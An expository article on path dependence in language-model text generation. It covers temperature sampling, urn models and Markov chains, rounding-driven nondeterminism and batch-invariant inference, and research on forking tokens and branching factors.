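# Path dependence in long language-model generation: how random seeds, prompt wording and early feedback shape the final output

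## How a language model's early text can shape the rest

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, adds one to the end, and repeats. Because each added token becomes part of the input for the next, a small difference near the start, such as a different first word or a comma in the instructions, can lead to a different answer, length or tone, though it can also disappear within a sentence.

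A run is one complete generation or conversation, from prompt to end. Path dependence means that early events in a run have a lasting effect on its final properties. The way language models generate text makes path dependence possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it occurs.

### One token at a time

The text that precedes the next token, prompt included, is the prefix. From the prefix the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

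pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

The number T is the temperature. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) explains that values below 1 shift probability towards tokens that were already likely, and values above 1 shift it towards unlikely ones. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises that of the more likely token from 0.6 to 0.69. At temperature 2, taking square roots and rescaling lowers it from 0.6 to 0.55. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

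At any higher temperature, the program uses a random number to choose each token. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If "letter" covers 0 to 0.6 and "door" covers the rest, a draw of 0.37 gives "letter" and a draw of 0.81 gives "door". Computers generate these numbers from a starting number, the seed, which determines the whole sequence. Two runs with the same prompt, settings and seed should therefore give the same text, as long as the computed probabilities also match.

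The program then appends the chosen token to the prefix and starts again. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) calls each pass a "generation unit" and counts ten in a ten-word sentence, each taking the earlier outputs as part of its input. Ordinary generation has no step for removing a token, so an earlier token stays in place even if later text contradicts it or includes an apology for it.

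Take a request for a two-sentence story, and a run that has reached "Mara opened the". One draw gives:

> Mara opened the letter. It was from her brother.

Another gives:

> Mara opened the door. It was snowing again.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁).

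In the story, "letter" or "door" contributes one factor and then appears after the bar, as part of the condition, in every later factor. The second sentence begins "It was" in both versions. The probability that "from" comes next might be 0.3 after the letter and perhaps 0.002 after the door. These figures are invented, but "from" is clearly more likely after the letter. A much older kind of model, which uses only the last two tokens, would give "from" the same probability in both versions, because those tokens are "It was" in each.

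Not every early word changes the rest of the text this much. If the heroine had been called Nora, the name would recur but the plot would be much the same. Whether an early difference lasts therefore depends on the property one measures. Researchers call a token a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative greatly changes the distribution of outcomes. The product formula cannot identify these tokens, because it holds for any probability distribution over texts, including one in which each word is drawn independently and earlier words have no effect on later ones.

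### A term from economics

The vocabulary for these questions comes from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when "temporally remote events", including chance events, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its type bars from jamming, and the Remington company sold the resulting machine. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Touch typing then arrived and was taught from the beginning on Remington's layout. Employers bought machines with the layout typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry had settled on QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the original reason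 for it.

*The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) describes a series of articles in which Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged both the accuracy of the QWERTY case and the theory built on it. The mathematical argument, however, does not rely on the typewriter example. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies and buyers who arrive in random order, half of them naturally preferring each technology. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, buyers of both kinds turn to whichever is behind, and the effects of the random order average out. If adoption makes a technology more attractive, then once one is far enough ahead, even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose it, and it takes every later sale.

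Arthur's test for whether small events matter in the long run applies to text almost unchanged. Two histories start with different sequences of early chance events, and the test is whether the gap between their outcomes shrinks to zero as they continue. If it does for all but extremely unlikely sequences, the process is ergodic, meaning that its long-run behaviour does not depend on how it began.

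*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes processes in which the next outcome depends on the past from those in which the long-run distribution of outcomes does. In one of its examples, someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back, and adds a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, but the urn always drifts back to an even mixture. Nearly every token a language model generates depends on earlier text in this weaker sense, almost by construction, but a lasting effect has to be shown.

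Language-model researchers have since adopted the term "path dependence". In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use it to describe how the opening of a reasoning text influences its answer. They cite David but describe path dependence as a theory of human thinking, although it did not originate as one.

Machine-learning researchers also use "path dependence" in another sense, which the essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. In this sense, the early events include, for instance, which internal mechanisms the network acquires first, and the outcome is the finished model. One would study this by training several models with different training seeds and comparing them. To study path dependence within a generation run, one generates many texts from a single finished model, whose parameters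 no longer change. The two kinds of path dependence are logically independent. For example, training might produce practically the same model every time, and that model might still write stories whose course depends on their fourth word.

### A run that forgets, and one that takes its time

In a simple example, each sentence of a text is either formal or casual, and keeps the style of the one before it with probability 0.9. If the first sentence is formal, the second is formal with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.82, which is 0.9 × 0.9 for staying formal throughout plus 0.1 × 0.1 for switching to casual and back.

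The effect of the start at step t is the difference between two chances of being formal, one for a run that began formal and one for a run that began casual. This difference starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so after t steps it is 0.8 to the power t. That is 0.33 after five steps, 0.11 after ten, and about 0.01 after twenty, when the two runs have chances of 0.506 and 0.494. A reader who sees only the twentieth sentence can then learn almost nothing about the first, which is what "forgetting the start" means. The opening still has a small effect on the totals. The differences over all steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so a formal opening leads to five more formal sentences on average than a casual one, however long the text becomes.

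If the probability of keeping the style rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the effect of the start is multiplied by 0.998 at each step instead of 0.8. It is still 0.96 after twenty steps and takes about two thousand steps to fall below 0.02. Each style is then a metastable state, which a run stays in for a long time but eventually leaves. If the probability were exactly 1, the run would be locked into the style of its first sentence.

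### Urns

The two-state chain responds only to the latest sentence, but a language model can use the whole prefix. The simplest process that depends on its whole history is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the colours stand for two styles of sentence, each new sentence takes a style with probability equal to that style's share of the sentences so far, counting one imaginary sentence of each style at the start.

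After four draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained zero, one, two, three or four red balls. Page shows why with the case of three balls of one colour and one of the other. Drawing the three first has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, and drawing the odd one first has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5. Both products equal 1/20, and there are four possible orders, so the total is 1/5. Every possible number of red balls is equally likely after any number of draws, so in the long run the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

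A red first draw raises the expected final share of red balls from 1/2 to 2/3, and the chance that red ends up in the majority from 1/2 to 3/4. After that draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the share of red is 2/3. The next draw raises the share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 2/4 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3, and the average stays there at every later step. A draw's influence falls quickly as balls are added. In an urn with fifty balls of each colour, one more red draw moves the expected final share by about half a percentage point.

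Page would call this "phat dependence" rather than path dependence, because the urn's future depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, not on the order in which they arrived. The urn still counts as path dependent under the definition used here, which requires only that early events have lasting effects. Language models can also be sensitive to order.

Finished texts can look path dependent even when their early parts did not influence the later ones. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that picking a hidden bias at random between 0 and 1, then repeatedly tossing a coin with that bias, produces sequences with the same probabilities as the urn's. Early reds tend to go with later reds in the coin's sequences too, but they don't cause them. Forcing the first draw to be red distinguishes the two mechanisms, because it shifts the urn's later draws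 but not the coin's later tosses. When a language model has a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the text so far affects what follows, as past draws do in the urn, and no hidden bias varies between runs. But when a researcher pools runs from different prompts, the prompt can act as the hidden bias. A behaviour that appears early and late in the same conversations may therefore come from the prompt, so measuring carryover (the raised chance that a behaviour shown in one turn appears again in the next) requires experiments that change the early turn and hold the rest constant.

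### When the leader gets more than its share

Franchini's review covers a generalisation of the Pólya urn in which the chance that the next ball is a given colour can be any function of that colour's share so far. If a share x of the first n sentences has style A, and the next sentence has style A with probability f(x), then the expected change in the share is (f(x) − x)/(n + 1). The share tends to rise where f(x) is larger than x, tends to fall where f(x) is smaller, and has no tendency either way where the two are equal. In the Pólya urn f(x) = x, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, whatever its value.

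Suppose instead that

f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

A style that makes up 60 per cent of the text so far is now used for the next sentence with probability 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. Solving f(x) = x gives three resting points, 0, 1/2 and 1. Between 1/2 and 1, f(x) is greater than x, so the share rises; between 0 and 1/2, it falls. The resting point at 1/2 is therefore unstable, while 0 and 1 are stable. These two are attractors, states to which runs from different starting points return, though an attractor can also be a repeating cycle. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points from which runs reach it. Here the basin of 1 is every share above one half, but in a short text a few chance draws can still carry a run to the other side of one half.

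Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wide class of such systems, in which early random fluctuations select one of several possible end states. David had already used a result of theirs to argue that, if an advantage keeps reinforcing itself without limit, one colour's share will approach 100% with certainty, though nobody can predict which colour.

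The temperature formula gave the same 0.69 earlier because temperature 0.5 also squares the probabilities and rescales them. A toy model could choose between two styles for each sentence and, at temperature 1, give each style a probability equal to its share of the text so far. At that temperature, it is a Pólya urn. At 0.5, it locks in to one style. At 2, the formula takes square roots, so a style with a share of 0.6 has only a 0.55 chance of being used in the next sentence, and the text drifts back to an even mixture wherever it began. Real models apply temperature to tokens rather than styles, and their probabilities need not match the shares so far, so the toy model doesn't predict how any real model behaves. It does show that the same preferences can produce lock-in or erase the effect of the early text, depending on a setting that users routinely change.

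Reinforcement alone does not guarantee that an early lead will last. In one of Franchini's examples, each newcomer looks at three earlier choices picked at random and follows their majority with probability p. If p is above one half, newcomers are more likely to choose the more popular option. But an even split remains stable until p reaches 5/6, and two lasting majorities appear only above that value. At p = 0.9, the leading option holds about 85 per cent and the other about 15 per cent. For a language model, the equivalent of a p between one half and 5/6 would be a measurable carryover from turn to turn that never becomes permanent.

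### What a finite run can show

These classifications concern long-run behavior, but generated texts end. Strictly speaking, a language model sampled at a temperature above zero may never lock in. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a model can take in only a fixed number of tokens, its context window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. The number of possible window contents is enormous but finite, and because every token keeps some probability, a run can get from any full window to any other. The long-run distribution of text is therefore unique and does not depend on the prompt.

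Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on zeros and ones with a window of three digits. It reached its long-run distribution after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but at 0.2 it had not reached it after a million. For a large model, their general bound gives no information until a run is at least twice as long as the window, and most runs end well before that. Page had made the same point about historical processes, arguing that with enough states, the time to equilibrium can be so long that the prediction means nothing. The argument also doesn't apply at temperature zero, or where a system discards improbable tokens before drawing, because some transitions then become impossible. A greedy run that never stopped would eventually loop, because a window would repeat and the model would continue from it as it did the first time.

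In practice, a metastable run can therefore look identical to a locked-in one. Suppose the chain that keeps its style with probability 0.999 from each sentence to the next generates 200 sentences. The style never changes in 82 per cent of these runs.

Slow change blurs the other boundaries too. The squared urn ends with one style only, but by Franchini's equation for large urns, (2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)), where x is the share of one style, grows in proportion to the length of the text. The text therefore has to become almost eleven times as long for the share to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A run at 60 per cent after 100 sentences would need more than a thousand to reach 90 per cent. Under the majority rule with p = 0.8, by contrast, the effect of the start eventually disappears, but close to balance the text must grow about a thousandfold for an initial imbalance to shrink by half, so the imbalance would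 look permanent.

More runs give stronger evidence that a style is permanent, but only up to a point. If twenty runs of 200 sentences each show no change of style, the style has held for 4,000 sentences in total. Assuming the chance of a change is the same at every sentence, this result rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a chance above about 3/4,000, or 0.00075, per sentence. A style that lasts 1,500 sentences on average before changing could still produce it.

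## Identical requests that diverge without any random sampling

A model that receives the same prompt twice often writes different texts, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. Using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens per run, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

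All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the 992 must have split later into at least 72. When the lab repeated the test with software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

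### How rounding picks a different word

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose there is room for three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, though the exact answer is zero.

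A language model computes its scores from very long sums, usually in a 16-bit number format. The common format BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, which is less precise than three decimal digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23 but takes twice the memory.

Other people's requests can change the order of addition. A server processes requests together in batches on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores working in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can work through whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some changes in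 batch size did not affect the outputs, since the software can use the same order of addition for a group of sizes.

The effect on the scores is tiny, and usually one token is so far ahead that nothing happens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a change. If the leading token has score u₁ and a rival has score u₂, and a different way of rounding adds d₁ and d₂ to them, the rival overtakes the leader when

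d₂ − d₁ > u₁ − u₂.

They compared BF16 with FP16, not different batch sizes, but the same condition applies. In TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching formats typically changed the gap between two scores by about 0.037. By the temperature formula, that is enough to overturn a lead of 50.9 per cent to 49.1, but not a much larger one.

The switch changed TinyLlama's text on 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had exactly equal BF16 scores where the texts first differed. In the texts that agreed, the top token's median lead over the second at a comparable point was 5.9, which makes it about 365 times as probable.

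Exact ties are common because BF16 is so coarse. Between 16 and 32, for example, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the probabilities from two runs at the token where they diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91; in the other, "have" had 46.65 and "know" 46.64. The first pair corresponds to a score gap of 0.125, one BF16 step in that range, and the second to a tie.

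After the flip, the two runs have different prefixes, so the texts can drift apart without any further help from rounding.

### Why parallel threads are only part of the story

Thinking Machines Lab calls a common explanation for why identical requests diverge incomplete. The explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions also happen in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues.

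The unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish does not fully explain why identical requests diverge. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same answer to the last bit every time. Some GPU programs let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, but a model generating text typically uses none of them. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return exactly the same texts. Du and colleagues likewise found that repeated runs matched bit for bit when the number format and batch size were fixed. In practice, the set of requests a server receives varies unpredictably, which also causes divergence on servers that run on ordinary processors.

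Text generation can therefore be repeatable even with parallel computing, as long as the order in which numbers are added does not depend on the batch.

### Batch-invariant computation and its price

A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result, to the last bit, whichever other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in the model that add up long lists of numbers to make them batch-invariant. For matrix multiplication, it divided the work the same way at every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20 per cent.

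Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder, because with a long text the software has to split the sum to keep the GPU busy. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, then choose a different number of pieces when the load changes. The lab instead fixed the piece size at 256 tokens, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries always fall in the same places.

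In the lab's speed test, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34 per cent slowdown for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers.

Later tests found larger slowdowns. *BlockLock* (2026) measured more than double the normal response time for the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another such program. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the time per token rose to between 1.6 and 6.3 times normal in SGLang and between 2.8 and 10.3 times in vLLM, depending on the load. Some of the largest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Requests that don't need repeatable output can be slowed too. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single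 request that needed it forced the whole batch onto the slower software, and throughput fell by 56 per cent.

Newer designs avoid most of this slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* keep the fast software but hold the batch shape constant. In *BlockLock*'s tests on vLLM, this added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to the response time. Xin and colleagues stop the server from choosing among its fast programs based on the batch, and stay within 4 to 17 per cent of normal performance. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant software built for that model family from the start, with minimal overhead.

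### Different words, mostly the same answer

Rounding can certainly change the wording, but the evidence that it changes anything a reader would care about varies with the task.

Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of server load. They ran two models with greedy decoding on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, at three levels of load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. Du and colleagues changed only the number format.

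| Experiment | Model and task | Texts that changed | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server load (Xin and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, school maths | 60% | 2.5% |
| Server load (Xin and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B, school maths | 37% | 1.2% |
| BF16 or FP16 (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, school maths | 82% | 19% |
| BF16 or FP16 (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 74% | 2.4% |

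The outcome is the final answer in the first two rows, whether the answer was correct in the third, and whether the program passed its tests in the fourth. In three of the four rows, runs whose texts diverged because of an early accident still nearly always had the same outcome.

The 19 per cent comes from a small model that solved only about a quarter of the problems in that set-up. It solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its overall score moved only from 27 to 28 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 per cent, the result changed on only 2 per cent of problems. A model's answer may be easier to change when its confidence in the answer is low, but Du and colleagues rightly say that two cases cannot establish how the effect varies with accuracy.

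Rounding has much larger effects on long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the 30 hard competition problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9 percentage points in BF16 (nearly three problems), 6 points in FP16 and zero in FP32. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was only about 1 point even in BF16.

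The length of the reasoning varied even more. In BF16, the standard deviation across set-ups in the number of tokens this model wrote for a given AIME question averaged about 9,200. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, it was 211. Part of the difference arises because the test allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048. In FP32, the variation on AIME disappeared for all four models. On MATH500, over 90 per cent of the reasoning model's texts diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

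A rounding difference can change how long a model reasons and, on hard problems, whether it gets the answer right. The experiments cannot show that the first flipped token caused these changes, because rounding differences keep affecting the run until it ends. To find out which flips matter, researchers would have to replace one token and resample from there, as they do to identify forking tokens.

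There is no comparable evidence for style or tone, because none of these studies measured them. Thinking Machines Lab counted its 80 Feynman texts but did not grade them. A flipped token could well change a story's voice from formal to casual, but this is conjecture.

### What a fixed seed does not fix

At temperatures above zero, a seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities they are compared with. In the earlier story example, "letter" covered draws from 0 to 0.6. If rounding moves that boundary to 0.5999, a draw of 0.59995 gives "door" instead. If a boundary shifted by that much at every token, one draw in 10,000 would land in the gap on average, and a text of 10,000 tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one changed token.

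This matters less when results are averaged over many runs. On MATH500, with four sampled runs per problem, Yuan and colleagues found that average accuracy varied more between set-ups in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models, though never by more than about 0.6 points. The pattern did not hold on AIME, where, with 64 runs per problem, the Qwen-based reasoning model varied less in BF16 (0.37 points) than in FP32 (0.74). AIME has only 30 problems, so ordinary sampling noise can easily hide the effect of rounding.

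Both major open-source programs now offer a mode meant to make seeded runs repeatable. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and includes an example with a seed at temperature 0.7. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also covers random sampling. When Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's mode, seeded runs produced identical output if every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. The output changed in all 20 tests in which one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, which discards the least probable tokens.

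Batch invariance alone also doesn't make outputs match across different machines. Splitting the model over a different number of GPUs changes the order of addition again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* offers a separate set of programs for this problem.

Commercial services offer limited or no guarantees that the same seed will reproduce the same output. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* marks the seed setting as deprecated and describes it as a "best effort" with no guarantee. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the reported system version both match. Cohere's *Predictable outputs* states that the same seed returns the same tokens, but adds that updates to the model may break this.

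Some of Anthropic's models do not let users choose greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, setting the temperature can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The surest way to reproduce a text token for token is therefore to run a downloadable model in a batch-invariant mode and keep the hardware and software versions fixed. An experiment that compares the distribution of outcomes over many runs does not need exact reproduction.

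## Single sampled words that change the outcome

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested the probable alternatives at every position of a text to find forking tokens. They expected a few tokens to change the outcome and most to affect only the surface of what follows. Choosing "spaceship" instead of "hotel" after "Billy woke up in a" will change the story, but they suspected that even words as minor as "a" and "the" might be forking tokens.

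### Resampling at every position

Forking Paths Analysis starts from one text, the base path, which the model writes by greedy decoding. At each position, it lists up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. For each of these tokens, the model receives the base path up to that position with the token added, and writes 30 new continuations. A second model records the outcome of each continuation, such as the answer "B" in a multiple-choice test.

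Let o(t, w) be the share of each outcome among the continuations that have token w at position t. Averaging over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, gives the outcome distribution at that position:

o(t) = Σ_w P(w | base path before t) × o(t, w).

In the earlier story, "letter" had probability 0.6 and "door" 0.4. Suppose 80 per cent of the stories about the letter end happily and 30 per cent of those about the door do. Before the model samples the word, the chance of a happy ending is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Sampling "letter" raises it to 0.80, and sampling "door" lowers it to 0.30. If the word made no difference to the ending, the chance would stay at 0.60 either way.

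The printed formula also weights each continuation by its probability. That would be correct for a complete list of possible continuations, but in a random sample the probable ones already appear more often, so weighting them counts their probability twice. If each token in one 100-token continuation were 5 per cent less probable than the corresponding token in another, the first continuation would get only 0.6 per cent of the second's weight, so one or two of the 30 samples could determine the result. A plain average of the samples avoids this problem.

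To find sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues measured the distance between o(t) and the starting distribution, o(0), which gives a single curve. They then used a statistical program to fit the curve with straight segments and estimate the probability that it had at least one break, or change point. They counted a text as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break, which means a probability above 90 per cent. They call the ratio of the two probabilities a Bayes factor, though strictly it is one only if the two possibilities were equally probable beforehand. The program tended to find false breaks in nearly flat curves, so they adjusted its noise setting by hand.

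They applied the method to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Each question took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so they tested only around 30 questions per task. The table shows the share of texts with at least one change point and a survival rate, explained below.

| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
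| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice maths | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | A short story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In LastLetter, AQuA and MMLU, many of these change points came near the end of the text, where the model writes its answer. In one physics question, the text set up an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, and then gave 9.8. At that position, "9" had a probability of 54 per cent and "8" had 29 per cent. A change point this late means only that the answer was undetermined until the model wrote it. In HotpotQA and the two maths tasks, most change points fell in the middle of the text, where a sampled word had more remaining text to influence.

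### From Robin Tunney to Mia Sara

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was also the one GPT-3.5 gave most often when it started afresh, about 40 per cent of the time. It remained the most common answer until token 34, where the greedy text named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the outcome distribution collapsed onto Sara. The text later placed Sara in a film she did not appear in, but the answer had settled before that error. When "Robin" replaced "Mia" at token 34, the continuations led to completely different answers.

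The finished text does not show this. When Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 at the end of the text for its answer and its confidence, it answered "Mia Sara" with nearly 100 per cent confidence.

Greedy decoding also produced the wrong answer here, although the right one was the most common among sampled runs. Taking the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable answer. The same thing happened with a school maths problem whose answer is 21. Most fresh runs got 21, but the greedy text ended at $3,528. The greedy text had two change points, both at opening brackets that introduced unnecessary detail. At the second, the bracket made $3,528 the most likely answer, while the word "by" would have made $504 the most likely.

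Across all the texts, a token's probability had almost no relation to whether it was a change point, and the slight correlation was positive, so forks were not simply places where the model wrote an improbable token.

### The chance of avoiding every fork

Change points show where the outcome distribution shifted along the base path. They can miss alternative tokens that would have changed the outcome if sampled. To account for these, Bigelow and colleagues borrowed survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. The hazard at position t, written h(t), is the total probability of the alternative tokens whose outcome distribution differs from the base token's by more than a threshold. At the threshold used for the table, with two possible outcomes, an alternative counts if it shifts about 42 percentage points of probability from one outcome to the other,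 for example from an even split to 92 against 8.

The chance of drawing none of these alternatives up to position t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard is only 1 per cent at every token, the chance of avoiding every fork over 200 tokens is S = 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13. This value happens to equal the mean survival in MMLU.

The paper prints a different equation, S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t). This is probably a mistake, since the reported numbers fit the standard formula. The two equations agree for one token. For more than one, the printed version gives the chance that at least one position has no fork, rather than the chance that every position has none. With hazards of 1 per cent, it equals 0.9999 after two tokens and climbs towards 1, whereas the paper's survival curves fall. For it to give the 0.13 reported for MMLU, the hazards would have to multiply to 0.87,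 which would make a fork almost certain at nearly every token.

A survival rate of 0.20 does not mean that 80 per cent of runs give a different answer. The calculation returns to the base path after every harmless alternative, but a real run that draws one stays off that path and meets other hazards. In CoinFlip, mean survival was only 0.20, yet GPT-3.5 was nearly certain of its answer from the first token in most of the texts, so fresh runs must have agreed. Some of the measured hazards may also be noise, because each is estimated from 30 continuations. Survival did not correlate with the number of change points across texts.

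### How many next tokens are plausible

A fork needs at least two plausible tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how often a model has that choice with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It builds on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible tokens have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

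and the branching factor is e raised to the average entropy per token. Four equally likely tokens at every step give a branching factor of 4. Two tokens with probabilities of 95.5 and 4.5 per cent give 1.2.

Yang, Li and Holtzman compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had also received alignment training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. Alignment training cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, but the drop could be much larger at the opening positions, from about 12 to 1.2.

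This makes seeds matter less in chat models. If 12 first tokens are equally likely, two runs with different seeds choose the same one 8 per cent of the time. If there are only two possible first tokens, with probabilities of 95.5 and 4.5 per cent, the runs agree 91 per cent of the time. The texts can still differ later, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each token. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 100-token reply has 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, effectively different versions.

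Those choices need not be spread evenly. Nine tokens with no alternative and a tenth with six equally likely options also give a branching factor of 1.2. Real text is closer to this uneven case. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) recorded the entropy of the tokens that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote on competition maths problems. Most tokens had very low entropy, and a small minority had high entropy. In a model like this, changing the seed mainly affects which tokens are chosen at a few positions, and the rest of the text follows almost automatically from those tokens.

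The effect on answers depends on the model. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested models on science and maths questions under cautious and loose sampling settings. With the loose settings, the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, but its chat version fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent. They describe drops of less than 10 per cent as typical of aligned models. However, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a fifth of its accuracy, falling from 63.0 to 50.5 per cent.

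A low branching factor also doesn't guarantee stable answers. Two reasoning models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both had a factor of 1.23 in one test, but the accuracy of single sampled answers had a standard deviation of 27 points in the smaller model and 14 in the larger. This can happen because the branching factor only measures how many ways a text can continue, and the choice between them can affect the answer a little or a lot.

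Part of the narrowing may come from a few stock phrases. Yang, Li and Holtzman had a small chat model supply one word when the base model, Llama-3-70B, was unsure of its next token. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. They take this as a sign that alignment training mostly uses openings such as "Sure" to steer a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contains. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the first token can also change how long a model reasons.

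### Why later tokens become more predictable

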